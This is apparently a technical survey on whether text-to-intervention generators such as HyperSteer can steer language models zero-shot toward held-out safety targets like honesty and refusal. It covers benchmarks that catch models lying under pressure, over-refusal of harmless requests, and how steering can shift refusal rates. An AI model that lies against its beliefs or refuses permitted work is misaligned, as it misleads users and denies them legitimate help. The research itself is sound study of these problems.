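# Zero-shot generalization of behavior-conditioned control to held-out safety targets

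## Behavior-conditioned control and what counts as a held-out target

In behavior-conditioned control, a separate trained system, called a generator, turns a written description of a desired behavior into an intervention, which is a change to a language model's internal state or weights. The model then answers prompts with that change in place. Engineers can also build interventions without a generator, one behavior at a time, by collecting examples of the behavior and fitting the change to them. With a generator, they do not have to collect examples for each new behavior, provided that the generator works on behaviors its training did not cover. Those behaviors are its held-out targets, and success on them without any examples is zero-shot generalization. The safety behaviors that researchers have studied most closely in this connection are honesty and the refusal of harmful requests.

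HyperSteer is one such generator. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, trained it on about 16,000 short descriptions and illustrate the format with "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". It returns an intervention for any text, including "answer honestly even when the user prefers a falsehood", but its training gives only weak grounds for expecting that intervention to make the model more honest. The descriptions come from AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) presented in *AXBENCH*. They are machine-written labels for features inside a language model, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or code with syntax errors. A judge model then rates how well each reply incorporates the concept. Mentioning the concept is enough when it is a bridge, but a reply could praise honesty at length, tell the user the preferred falsehood, and still earn a good concept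 score.

### Interventions and generators

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector h of a few thousand numbers. Each layer computes a result from this vector and adds it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) describes how an edit to the residual stream spreads to every later layer, because each computes from the edited vector, and to unedited tokens when they attend to edited ones.

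A steering vector is the simplest edit of this kind. The usual recipe runs the model on texts that show the behavior and on texts that do not, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the behavior) − mean(h without it)

Wu and colleagues use 144 examples per concept, half of them showing the concept. During generation, h becomes h + a·v, where the number a sets the strength. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, point out that a small value may leave the behavior unchanged, while a large one can push activations outside their natural range and make the text incoherent. The right value also differs between prompts.

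An adapter changes the model's weights instead. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a layer that computed Wz from its input z now computes Wz + ABz, where A and B are thin matrices whose product has low rank. *Zhyper* (2025) defines it this way. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 parameters, compared with almost 17 million in the matrix itself. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) states that a steering vector adds a constant offset, whereas an adapter's effect depends on the layer's input and so varies with what the model is writing.

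Many generators are hypernetworks, neural networks that output the parameters of another network or an intervention on that network. The notation g(s, x) covers them all, where s is the description and x is the prompt. Designs differ in what g actually uses, which affects what a held-out result can mean.

Some generators take only the description as input, so g(s, x) reduces to g(s) and every prompt receives the same intervention. One version of HyperSteer outputs a single vector per description. *Parametric Skills* (2026) applies the scheme to adapters, using a frozen text encoder to embed the description and a hypernetwork to output the matrices A and B for each layer. *LatentSkill* (2026) surveys several related methods, including Text-to-LoRA. An operator can compute, store and inspect such an intervention before any prompt arrives. But an honest model should contradict some users and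 agree with others, depending on the prompt, and a constant vector has to produce both behaviors.

Other generators also take the prompt as input. HyperSteer's strongest version uses the model's activations on x to produce its vector. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng et al., 2026) goes further with FLAS, which moves each activation in three small steps and recomputes the direction at every step and every token. If the direction never changes, the steps add up to h + a·v, so ordinary steering is a special case of FLAS.

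In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) train one low-rank adapter on preference pairs pooled across many concepts, then freeze it, instead of using a separate intervention for each description. The model receives the description as text along with the instruction, so the same weights shift the activations differently for different descriptions. This design is close to ordinary prompting. The same text, such as "answer honestly", can be given to the model without the adapter, so a gain can be credited to the adapter only if the text alone achieves less.

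### Honesty and refusal as targets

Everyday speech runs honesty and truthfulness together. *Truthful AI* (2021) separates them by what a statement has to match. For every statement S that a system makes:

- an honest system believes S;
- a truthful system states S only if S is true.

A third property is being undeluded, which means the system believes only what is true. A model that believes a wrong date for a battle and reports that date is honest but untruthful. If it believes the right date but repeats the user's wrong one to please the user, it is neither honest nor truthful. If it says something true while believing the opposite, it is truthful but dishonest.

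A test of honesty must therefore establish what the model believes as well as what it says. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and treat a consistent answer as the belief. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 87.3%), while honesty fell (−59.9%). A generator tested on a factual quiz could thus appear to produce honesty when it had only improved recall.

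The honesty score counts lies, so it does not penalize a model for dodging the question. *Truthful AI* notes that, in the extreme case, a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements trivially satisfies all three definitions. An intervention that makes a model evasive would raise its honesty score, so a tester needs to count answers as well as lies.

*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar criterion for software testing. It defines a violation as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at the time of reporting, in a setting that calls for faithful communication. Omissions, hints and misplaced confidence do not count. This definition is narrower than what most people would want from an honest assistant, but it gives a generator a target that two people can check the same way.

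Refusal is similarly ambiguous. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases. In one, a model declines to write text that bullies a child. In the other, it declines to compare nuclear fission with fusion because it was instructed to refuse everything. The replies look much alike, but only the first is a safety refusal, which is triggered by the harmfulness of the request. The second is an example of refusal in general.

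Models also decline for other reasons. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses matched requests, such as one for a nonexistent person's phone number and one for a real person's. The model should decline the first for lack of knowledge and the second to protect privacy. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) adds requests that are too vague to answer, requests beyond the model's capabilities, and harmless requests that the model wrongly declines (over-refusal).

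Safety refusal as a target requires the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A generator that responds to "refuse harmful requests" by making the model refuse everything has induced general refusal but failed to produce the target behavior.

### A ladder of held-out tests

"Held-out" means that something was missing from training but doesn't specify what. The table orders the possibilities by how much is missing, with honesty as the tested behavior in every case.

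| What is new | What the generator's training contained | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | "Answer honestly", on other prompts | The same description on new questions |
| Wording | "Answer honestly" | "Never tell users something you believe is false" |
| Combination | "Answer honestly" and "answer in one sentence", separately | Both together |
| Target from a trained family | Other safety behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests | "Answer honestly" |
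| Family | Topics, formats and writing styles, with no safety behavior among the descriptions | "Answer honestly" |
| Safety target removed from every source | Descriptions, example replies and preference pairs, all cleared of honesty under any name | "Answer honestly" |

Most published splits fall in the upper and middle part of this table. Sun and colleagues' "held-in" set belongs in the top row because it pairs known descriptions with new prompts. Their "held-out" set has 500 descriptions that the generator never saw, drawn from the same pool as the training set. Jin and colleagues require both the concept and the prompt to be new and call this "strictly zero-shot". In their internal split, Jafari and colleagues use different concepts for training and testing but reuse the instructions. In these last three splits, the targets are new but probably belong to families seen in training. A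 pool of 16,000 machine-written labels may also contain near-synonyms, so some "new" targets may only reword training targets.

Combinations should count as a separate level of held-out target because a generator can succeed on them using behaviors it learned in training. *UniSteer* (2026) uses one text-conditioned model for behavioral traits, fine-grained concepts and requests that combine several constraints. If such a system has learned honesty and brevity separately, a request for both tests whether it can combine them, but shows little about how it would handle honesty if honesty had been absent from training.

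A generator can fail on a new target even when it was trained on similar ones. Penman trained one shared adapter on 66 instructions from five families, including 25 answer languages, and conditioned it on the base model's own embedding of each instruction. The adapter followed 50–85% of the trained instructions but 0 of 120 unseen instructions from the same families. It typically followed the nearest trained instruction instead, such as answering in French when asked for Italian. The internal codes for twenty trained languages varied along roughly two dimensions, and Italian was represented as a blend of trained languages. The training set was tiny compared with HyperSteer's, and Penman suspects that at least a hundred times as many instructions might be enough. A generator asked for honesty might similarly produce its nearest trained neighbor, perhaps bluntness or a formal tone, and the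 output would look like successful steering to anyone who did not measure honesty itself.

The ladder ranks tests by how much the tester withheld, so a lower rung need not be harder in every case, and the drop in performance at each step has to be measured. *Cue the Flow* (2026) grades robotics tests in a similar way, by whether the objects and the instructions are new. On a tabletop robot, a baseline policy scored 70.8 with seen objects and paraphrased instructions, 45.8 with unseen objects and familiar kinds of instruction, and 0.0 when both were new. On a mobile robot, the same baseline scored 33.3, 50.0 and 8.3 in those three conditions, so it did better in the second than in the first.

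The last two rungs differ in how thoroughly someone has searched the training material. A developer can leave safety behaviors off the list of descriptions and still train on replies that correct a user's mistake, or on preference pairs in which the more candid answer is preferred. Refusal can also be included as a type of format. Another of Penman's adapter sets lists "decline" alongside "haiku" and "all capitals", so a generator trained on that list has been trained on refusal, whatever its developer calls the category. Only a search of the training material itself, including the replies, can support the claim that a safety target was absent.

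### What "zero-shot" leaves out

Even the strictest standard for a held-out target applies only to the generator. The model that receives the intervention has usually been exposed to honesty and refusal already. Joad and colleagues describe refusal training as a standard part of aligning language models, and Son and colleagues observe that developers often do not disclose how they do it. The generator may also start with prior knowledge. HyperSteer starts from a copy of the base model with some layers removed, and FLAS encodes descriptions with the base model's first layers, so neither has to learn the meaning of "honestly" from scratch.

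Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that a model acquires its concepts in pretraining and that steering only changes how much weight the model gives them before it reads the prompt. Their equations predicted model behavior with an average correlation of 0.98 in five domains, though these were personas such as narcissism and moral nihilism, not honesty. If their account also applies to honesty, a generator's success would show that it found an intervention that makes the model draw on a concept it already has, not that it created honesty in the model.

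That is an easier task, but prior knowledge does not guarantee success. Penman's adapter failed on Italian because it could not turn the name of a new instruction into behavior, although its description embeddings carried usable meaning. The system could use the name of an untrained concept to find words marked with that concept, and it scored 95%, as well as it did on trained concepts.

### The transfer ratio

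A raw score on a held-out target is hard to interpret, because some targets resist steering by any method. The transfer ratio corrects for this by comparing the generator with a fitted intervention, one built from examples of the target itself:

transfer ratio = (zero-shot score − unsteered score) / (fitted score − unsteered score)

Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmful requests without steering. A steering vector fitted to examples of refusal raises this to 80%, and the generator, which was not trained on refusal, raises it to 50%. The zero-shot gain is 30 points and the fitted gain is 60, so the ratio of zero-shot to fitted gain is 0.5. If the generator had lowered refusal to 14%, the ratio would have been −0.1.

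The ratio can be misleading when the fitted vector's gain is small. If the fitted vector reached only 24% and the generator 22%, the ratio would again be 0.5, but the generator's gain would be only two points. The ratio also depends on which fitted method is used. In the AxBench results that Jin and colleagues reproduce for a small Gemma model, difference-of-means vectors score 0.178 on a scale from 0 to 2, and a learned alternative, ReFT-r1, scores 0.509. If the unsteered model scored near zero, the same generator's ratio would be almost three times as high with difference-of-means as the fitted method than with ReFT-r1.

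Published tables rarely include all the terms of the ratio. The fitted methods in that comparison have scores only for concepts in the training set, because they cannot steer toward a concept without examples of it. To compute the ratio for honesty, a tester must fit an intervention to honesty examples, withhold those examples from the generator, and score both interventions on the same new prompts. If the tester tunes the generated vector's strength a on honesty data, the result is no longer zero-shot because it depends on data from the target concept.

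## What theory says about targets outside the training set

The closest mathematical theory for held-out targets comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent moves through states and a reward function r scores each one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent trains without knowing which reward it will face, then must act well as soon as it is given one. The reward corresponds to the description in behavior-conditioned control, and the policy corresponds to the steered model's behavior.

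In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained one network, V(s, g), to estimate the value of any state s for any goal g, including goals absent from training. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, note that this generalization depends on how well the network interpolates. A new goal works if it is close enough to trained ones, but no theorem identifies which goals are close enough. In a review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) likewise say that success depends on how well the training rewards cover plausible later tasks. HyperSteer and most other generators have the same design as V(s, g), with the description in place of the goal. The stronger guarantees below apply to methods with more structure, so for a generator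 they describe a favorable case.

### Targets inside and outside the span

Successor features come with a guarantee, at the price of an assumption about the reward. Suppose d functions φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d) describe each state, such as a robot's speed and height, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = φ(s)·w. The value of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy is

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]·w = ψ(s, a)·w

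The successor features, written as the vector ψ, are the expected discounted totals of each feature. They do not depend on the reward, so the agent can learn them in advance. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) states the resulting theorem for a system that learns one policy for every weight vector z. When a reward arrives, the agent regresses it on the features, sets z to the coefficients and follows the policy for that z. If the reward lies in the span of the features, meaning that it exactly equals some weighted sum of them, this policy is optimal even though the agent never trained on that reward. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) still relies on the guarantee in this form.

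The regression also determines what happens to a reward outside the span. Least squares chooses z to minimize E[(r − φ·z)²] over the training states. Setting the derivative to zero gives

E[φ(r − φ·z)] = 0

so the leftover part of the reward, r − φ·z, is uncorrelated with every feature. The fitted part, φ·z, is the orthogonal projection of r onto the span. Because the leftover part is uncorrelated with the features, it has no influence on z, and two rewards that differ only in that part lead to the same policy.

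If the target is r = 0.6f + 0.8u, where f is a learned feature, u is orthogonal to all the learned features, and both have a mean square of 1, the regression recovers 0.6f and drops 0.8u. The projection keeps 36% of the target's squared norm, which is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best, so the agent behaves as if the target were f alone.

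For example, let f measure bluntness and u measure agreement between a reply and the model's beliefs. Blunt replies that misstate the beliefs might score 1 on f and −1 on u, while milder replies that match them score 0.5 on f and 1 on u. Under the full target, the blunt replies score −0.2 and the milder ones 1.1. The agent still chooses the blunt replies because they score higher on f.

The 36% does not predict performance, which depends on whether the part of the reward outside the features' span would have changed the ranking of behaviors. Touati and colleagues show that, for an agent moving left or right on a ring of n positions, the sine and cosine of the position's angle are enough features to give an optimal policy for reaching any position. Yet projecting the reward for reaching one position, which is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, onto the span of these features keeps only 2/n of its squared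 norm, or 2% when n = 100. The policy is still optimal because the projected reward peaks at the goal and falls away on both sides. In a maze with the coordinates x and y as features, no weighted sum ax + by peaks at an interior point, and Touati and colleagues found that methods whose features amounted to those coordinates learned no good policies.

Forward-backward representations learn the features as well. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, approximate the expected discounted visits to each future state by a product F·B, where F depends on the current state, action and policy, and B depends on the future state. Given a new reward r, the agent computes z = E[r·B] and picks the action that maximizes F·z. If the factorization is exact, this policy is optimal for every bounded reward. However, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can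 We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact factorization requires at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, and infinitely many in continuous environments. With fewer dimensions, the error in the estimated value is arbitrarily large for some rewards.

So the projection returns. If B is fixed and training on F succeeds, Touati and Ollivier prove that the policy is optimal for r_B, the projection of the reward onto the span of B, and that its loss in value on the true reward is at most

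2/(1 − γ) · max|r − r_B|

For the target (0.6, 0.8), with γ = 0.9 and each component at most 1 in absolute value, this bound is 16. That guarantee is very weak, because no policy can achieve a total return above 14.

Results in practice are much better than this worst case. Touati and colleagues tested forward-backward representations on 13 simulated tasks, such as walking, jumping and reaching points in a maze. The zero-shot agents averaged 81% of the score of agents trained on each task's reward with the same data. In this method, the policy and features depend on each other during training. Zheng and colleagues later simplified it and raised zero-shot performance by an average of 24% across ten domains. In both studies, the researchers withheld the rewards during training but tested the agents in the same bodies and surroundings.

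A linear steering-vector generator has the same limit. Suppose it maps a description's embedding e to We, where W is a matrix its developers fit by regularized least squares to reproduce the steering vectors v₁, …, v_n fitted for the training targets. Then W = Σ vᵢcᵢᵀ for some vectors cᵢ, so every output is a weighted sum of the training vectors. If the unit vector that would produce honesty has a component of length 0.6 in their span and one of length 0.8 orthogonal to it, no description can produce an output whose cosine similarity to that vector exceeds 0.6. HyperSteer is nonlinear, so its outputs can lie outside the span, but the component outside the span is not guaranteed to point toward the vector the new target needs.

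More training targets help a linear generator only if their vectors point in new directions. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) gives a corresponding result for agents, showing that their policies depend only on the span of the features, not on how designers divide that span into features. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) adds that the best features depend on which tasks will come up. Training only on topics therefore amounts to assuming that future targets will also be topics.

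Another guarantee also depends on distance to the trained targets. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that keeps its policies for earlier tasks and, on a new task, takes the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. The paper bounds the loss of this method by three terms: the distance from the new task to the nearest trained one, the part of the reward that the features cannot express, and the error in the learned successor features. Penman's adapter answered in French when asked for Italian, a failure that resembles the effect of a large distance term.

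### Assumptions that a generator breaks

*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* stresses that these guarantees assume the agent knows the full reward when it starts the task. The agent can then regress the reward on its features, because it can look up the reward in any state. The description "answer honestly" doesn't assign a score to any reply, so a generator has nothing to regress. It has to infer the equivalent of z from the words alone, and the accuracy of that step depends entirely on its training and its pretrained knowledge of language. Even if the generator's span contains honesty, it could therefore map the description to the wrong point in that span.

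The guarantees also cover only targets that can be scored by adding up a score for each state. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives a case in which the best policy picks actions uniformly at random. The standard method may not find this policy because it always picks the highest-scoring action. Honesty fits the additive form only if the state includes what the model believes, because a lie can't be identified from the reply alone.

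Touati and Ollivier's projection theorem also requires training data with positive density everywhere, meaning that the agent has some experience of every kind of state. But a generator trained on ordinary instructions may never have steered a reply to a harmful request, the kind of prompt where refusal matters.

Finally, the standard theorems assume that actions have the same consequences in training and in use. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and describes each environment's dynamics by a weight vector, p for the new environment and q for a training one. Its bound on the loss has extra terms that grow with κ = min(2, L‖p − q‖), where L is a constant, and are zero when the dynamics match. On small grid worlds, its method chose the right action 93.6% of the time for unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, compared with 86.7% for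 a method built only for changes in reward. This result belongs with the tests of unseen combinations on the ladder of held-out tests. For a generator, the dynamics include everything the language model does after the edit, so fine-tuning the model can change the effect of the same edit vector.

### Conditioning on an outcome and causing it

Another way to build a controllable system is to label past behavior with its outcome, train a model to predict the behavior from the label, and then ask for the outcome one wants. In reinforcement learning, the label is usually the return, which is the total reward of an episode. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write down what such a model learns with unlimited data:

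π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β is the policy that produced the data and g is the requested return. The model reweights β toward actions that preceded g. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same formula to several returns at once. However, the formula also upweights actions that preceded a good outcome by luck.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the problem with a small gamble. The data contain three actions in equal numbers. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is also a gamble but never pays exactly 1. Out of 300 episodes, 100 safe choices and 50 lucky gambles end with a reward of 1. A model asked for a reward of 1 copies this mixture, so it gambles a third of the time and earns

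(1/3)(−2.5) + (2/3)(1) = −0.17

on average, when it could have had 1 every time. More data would only reproduce the same proportions more exactly.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method works under three conditions:

- from every starting state, the data contain the requested return with probability at least α;
- the environment is nearly deterministic, so that an action has something other than its usual result with probability at most ε;
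- the agent updates its request as it goes, asking for 0.7 more after earning 0.3 toward a total of 1.

The shortfall from the requested return is then at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where H is the number of steps and the reward per step is at most 1. In a deterministic environment, the shortfall is zero. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.1 and H = 10, the bound is 12, which exceeds the largest possible return of 10. A held-out outcome has no labeled examples, so α is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

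Asking for a different return does not always help. In one example, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data. The rest of the data is a bad action that succeeds 10% of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half the successes. A model asked for success picks each one half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, although always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

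According to a theorem by Paster and colleagues, a model trained this way reliably achieves an outcome only if learning that the outcome occurred gives no extra information about the environment's random events. They therefore group episodes so that membership in a group gives no information about those events, and condition on the group's average return. On the gamble, this method earned the full 1.0, while ordinary return conditioning earned −0.02.

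Many language targets meet this condition because the model writes every token of its reply, so it alone determines whether the reply is in French, mentions a bridge or declines a request. But whether a reply is true also depends on facts outside it. Suppose half the training replies to hard questions are guesses, which are right half the time, and the rest admit ignorance. A developer labels every reply that contains no false statement. All the admissions and half the guesses get the label, so a third of the labeled replies are guesses, as in the gamble. A model that learns to imitate the labeled replies will guess on a third of hard questions, and half of those guesses will be false.

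Honesty labels have a further problem, because whether a reply is honest depends on what its author believes. A generator trained on honest replies by a better-informed writer may push the steered model to assert things it does not believe. Avoiding this would require labels that compare each reply with the steered model's beliefs, which is far more work than labeling text by topic.

### Many rules fit the same training targets

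Even perfect performance on the training targets does not show which rule the generator learned. Two rules that produce equally good interventions for every training description get the same loss, so the training data cannot distinguish them. For example, if inserting the named topic would satisfy every training description, the rule "insert the topic" would fit as well as "produce the behavior". The table shows where the two rules differ. The last row assumes that the user has insisted on a wrong date for a battle.

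| Description | "Insert the topic" | "Produce the behavior" |
|---|---|---|
| "The Golden Gate Bridge" | The reply mentions the bridge | The reply mentions the bridge |
| "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" | The reply discusses C++ | The reply is written in C++ |
| "Answer honestly" | The reply praises honesty and repeats the wrong date | The reply gives the date the model believes |

The C++ description comes from HyperSteer's own training format, so a real training set can contain targets that separate these two rules. But separating them does not identify the intended one, because a third rule, "make the reply look like text that carries this label", fits the bridge and the code equally well. If the target were honesty, a model following this third rule might write "To be perfectly frank" and then give the wrong date. Ruling it out requires training targets whose success depends on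 more than how the reply looks, such as its relation to the prompt or to the model's knowledge.

A generator's prior knowledge from its base model may still favor the intended reading of "answer honestly". But success on the training targets is little evidence of this, because the wrong rules succeed on them too. Experiments on goal misgeneralization show that learners sometimes settle on the wrong rule, pursuing a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

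The right intervention for a single target is also underdetermined. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) considers the matrix J of derivatives of the model's output with respect to the activations at the edited layer. To first order, adding a steering vector v to those activations changes the output by Jv. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then we cannot distinguish v from v + v₀ by measuring their first-order effects on the output.

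The difference can show up on new prompts, because J depends on the prompt. For example, if J = (1, 0) on the training prompts, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) both change the output by 1. On a new prompt with J = (1, 0.2), the first still changes it by 1, but the second changes it by 2. A generator trained to reproduce fitted vectors can therefore learn components that had no effect on the prompts used for fitting but change the output on others. Some ambiguity is harmless. Touati and Ollivier show that their F and B are never unique either, but the alternatives they construct by changing coordinates lead to the same policies.

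### Why refusal needs more than a constant push

Safety refusal is a conditional target, since the model should decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Let m(x) be the model's refusal score on prompt x, defined as the logit for starting a refusal minus the logit for starting to comply. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability, and if these are the only two options, the probability of refusing is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Adding a steering vector v with strength a to the activation h gives, to first order,

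m(h + a·v) ≈ m(h) + a·(k·v)

where k is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. If k is the same for harmful and harmless prompts, both scores move by the same amount, a·(k·v). The vector shifts the threshold for refusal but leaves the gap between the two kinds of prompt unchanged.

Suppose the unsteered score is −1 on a harmful request and −4 on a harmless one.

| Change in the refusal score | Harmful request refused | Harmless request refused |
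|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 2% |
| +2 on both | 73% | 12% |
| +4 on both | 95% | 50% |
| +4 on the harmful request only | 95% | 2% |

At +2, the constant vector raises refusal by 46 percentage points on the harmful request and by only 10 on the harmless one. This apparent selectivity comes from converting scores into probabilities, since the gap between the two scores is still 3. Pushing harder to catch the remaining harmful requests also makes the model refuse noticeably more harmless ones.

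A constant vector could still work despite this argument, because the gradient k can differ between harmful and harmless prompts, and with a large a the terms beyond first order matter. Later layers might also combine the added vector with the model's own representation of harm, so that it mainly affects harmful prompts. Joad and colleagues found that refusal involves more than a single direction, which is another reason to doubt that one fixed k describes every prompt. Still, the argument makes equal shifts the natural starting assumption, which a tester can check by measuring m on harmful and harmless prompts.

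An intervention that depends on the prompt can do better than a constant push. Setting g(s, x) = c(x)·v, where c(x) is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, produces the last row of the table. With a detector that misses 10% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the refusal rates would be about 88% on harmful prompts and 4% on harmless ones, still far better than a constant push can achieve. An adapter can act as this kind of gate even if the generator receives only the description. A rank-1 adapter adds A(B·z) to a layer's output, where z is the layer's input. If B·z is large only when z represents something harmful, and A points toward refusal, the adapter pushes toward refusal only on harmful prompts.

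A generator that can express such a gate may not learn one. If every training target is a topic or format that applies to all prompts, a constant vector can fit the training data as well as a gated one, so the generator is not trained to make an intervention depend on the request. Conditional targets, such as "answer in French when the user asks about food", would train this dependence while keeping refusal out of the training set.

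## Experiments that generate activation changes from descriptions

At least five systems published since June 2025 turn a written description into a change in a language model's activations. All five can steer toward some targets absent from their training, but none of the reported tests uses honesty or refusal as a target after excluding it from the training data. The evidence on safety targets is therefore indirect, and its strength depends on how far the new targets were from the trained ones, which varies widely between experiments.

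### The AxBench data and its scoring rule

AxBench supplies training or test data for four of the five systems. Its labels describe features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One label is "references to Java interfaces and their implementations". For each label, GPT-4o-mini answers ordinary instructions and works the concept into its replies. Jafari and colleagues cite a cost of less than one cent per label, which explains how training sets can hold thousands of labels.

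Sun and colleagues list ten of their held-out labels, which cover legal terminology, proper nouns, mathematical notation, time references, employment contracts and similar content. A reply can satisfy any of these by containing the right kind of words, whereas refusal depends on what the user requested and honesty depends on what the model believes.

A judge model gives each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2: c for the concept, i for following the instruction, and f for fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean,

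3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent, relevant reply that merely mentions the concept has c = 1 and i = f = 2, so it scores 1.5 out of 2. A reply that ignores the instruction scores 0, even if it is an apt refusal.

The judge seems about as reliable as a human rater on the concept score. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) compared a judge model with human annotators on 150 replies. The judge's concept score matched the human one exactly in 60% of cases, while two humans matched each other in 54%. The judge was harsher on fluency, giving a 1 to 73 replies that the humans rated 2. That judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model than the GPT-4o-mini that scored HyperSteer, so HyperSteer's judge may not agree with humans to the same degree.

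### New labels from the training pool

HyperSteer trains a hypernetwork to turn a description of a concept into a steering vector. Sun and colleagues add this vector to the residual stream of a frozen Gemma model at layer 20, at every token. The loss is the steered model's cross-entropy on the reply that GPT-4o-mini wrote for that concept, so it falls as the model gives that reply more probability. The gradient passes back through Gemma but updates only the hypernetwork.

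The no-context variant reads only the description. The cross-attention variant also attends, at each of its own layers, to Gemma's activations on the prompt. The in-context variant reads the description and the prompt as one text.

The table compares them with prompting and with two methods that learn a separate edit for each concept from examples of that concept. ReFT-r1 learns one vector per concept, and LoReFT learns a low-rank edit that varies with the activation. Labels marked "seen" were in HyperSteer's training set, but all test prompts were new.

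| Method | Gemma-2-2B, new labels | Gemma-2-2B, seen labels | Gemma-2-9B, new labels | Gemma-2-9B, seen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, no context | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 | 0.751 |
| HyperSteer, in context | 0.480 | 0.547 | 0.760 | 0.842 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.762 | 0.731 | 1.091 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | – | 0.509 | – | 0.630 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.722 | – | 0.777 |

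HyperSteer's cross-attention variant scores 18% lower on new labels than on seen ones with the smaller model, and 14% lower with the larger. The drop occurs because the labels are new, not because they are harder. Prompting, in which GPT-4o-mini turns the label into an instruction to include the concept, involves no training on either set and does slightly better on the new one. Prompting also beats every HyperSteer variant on new labels, so a developer who only wanted these concepts in the text could use a prompt instead.

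HyperSteer compares more favorably with fitted methods. On the smaller model, it scores 0.608 on concepts it had no examples of, while ReFT-r1 scores 0.509 on concepts it had examples of. If the unsteered model scores about zero, as three other models did in the *UniSteer* experiments, the transfer ratio is roughly 1.2 on the smaller model and 1.5 on the larger. With LoReFT as the fitted method, the ratios are about 0.84 and 1.2. These are estimates because the fitted methods were scored only on the seen labels.

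Part of this advantage comes from access to the prompt. ReFT-r1 adds the same direction for every prompt, so its closest counterpart is HyperSteer's no-context variant. The estimated ratio for that variant is 0.73 on the smaller model and 1.0 on the larger. HyperSteer can evidently construct a reasonable constant vector for a new label, and adjusting the vector to each prompt improves it considerably. That is encouraging for refusal, which needs such adjustment, but in AxBench the concept always has to be included, and the prompt affects only how.

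Sun and colleagues also found that training on more descriptions raises the score on new labels. Across training sets of 10 to about 16,000 descriptions, the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of descriptions, so going from 8,000 to 16,000 adds about as much as going from 80 to 160. As the training set grows, the computation HyperSteer needs to reach an equal loss on seen concepts falls toward 88 teraFLOPs per concept, compared with about 666 for one ReFT-r1 vector.

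This curve measures success on labels from the same source as the training set, so it cannot be extrapolated to targets of another kind. An ablation suggests that the held-out labels mostly reuse words and themes from the training pool. On a small test with ten held-out labels, a hypernetwork that started as a copy of Gemma scored 0.623, and one that started from random weights scored 0.582. The random network began with no knowledge of English, so it could handle a new label only if it had learned the relevant words from the training labels. A request for honesty would not benefit from this overlap unless some training labels concerned honesty.

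### How close a generated vector comes to a fitted one

Castillo and colleagues fitted interventions to the same held-out concepts that they gave their generator, so a proper transfer ratio can be calculated from their results, though for an unusual model. They pretrained Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with a separate control channel of 844 units. Each unit stands for a cluster of related sparse-autoencoder features and has a written description. During pretraining, the channel indicated which of these features the next stretch of text would contain, so the model learned to use it when predicting words. After pretraining, setting the units by hand steers the model.

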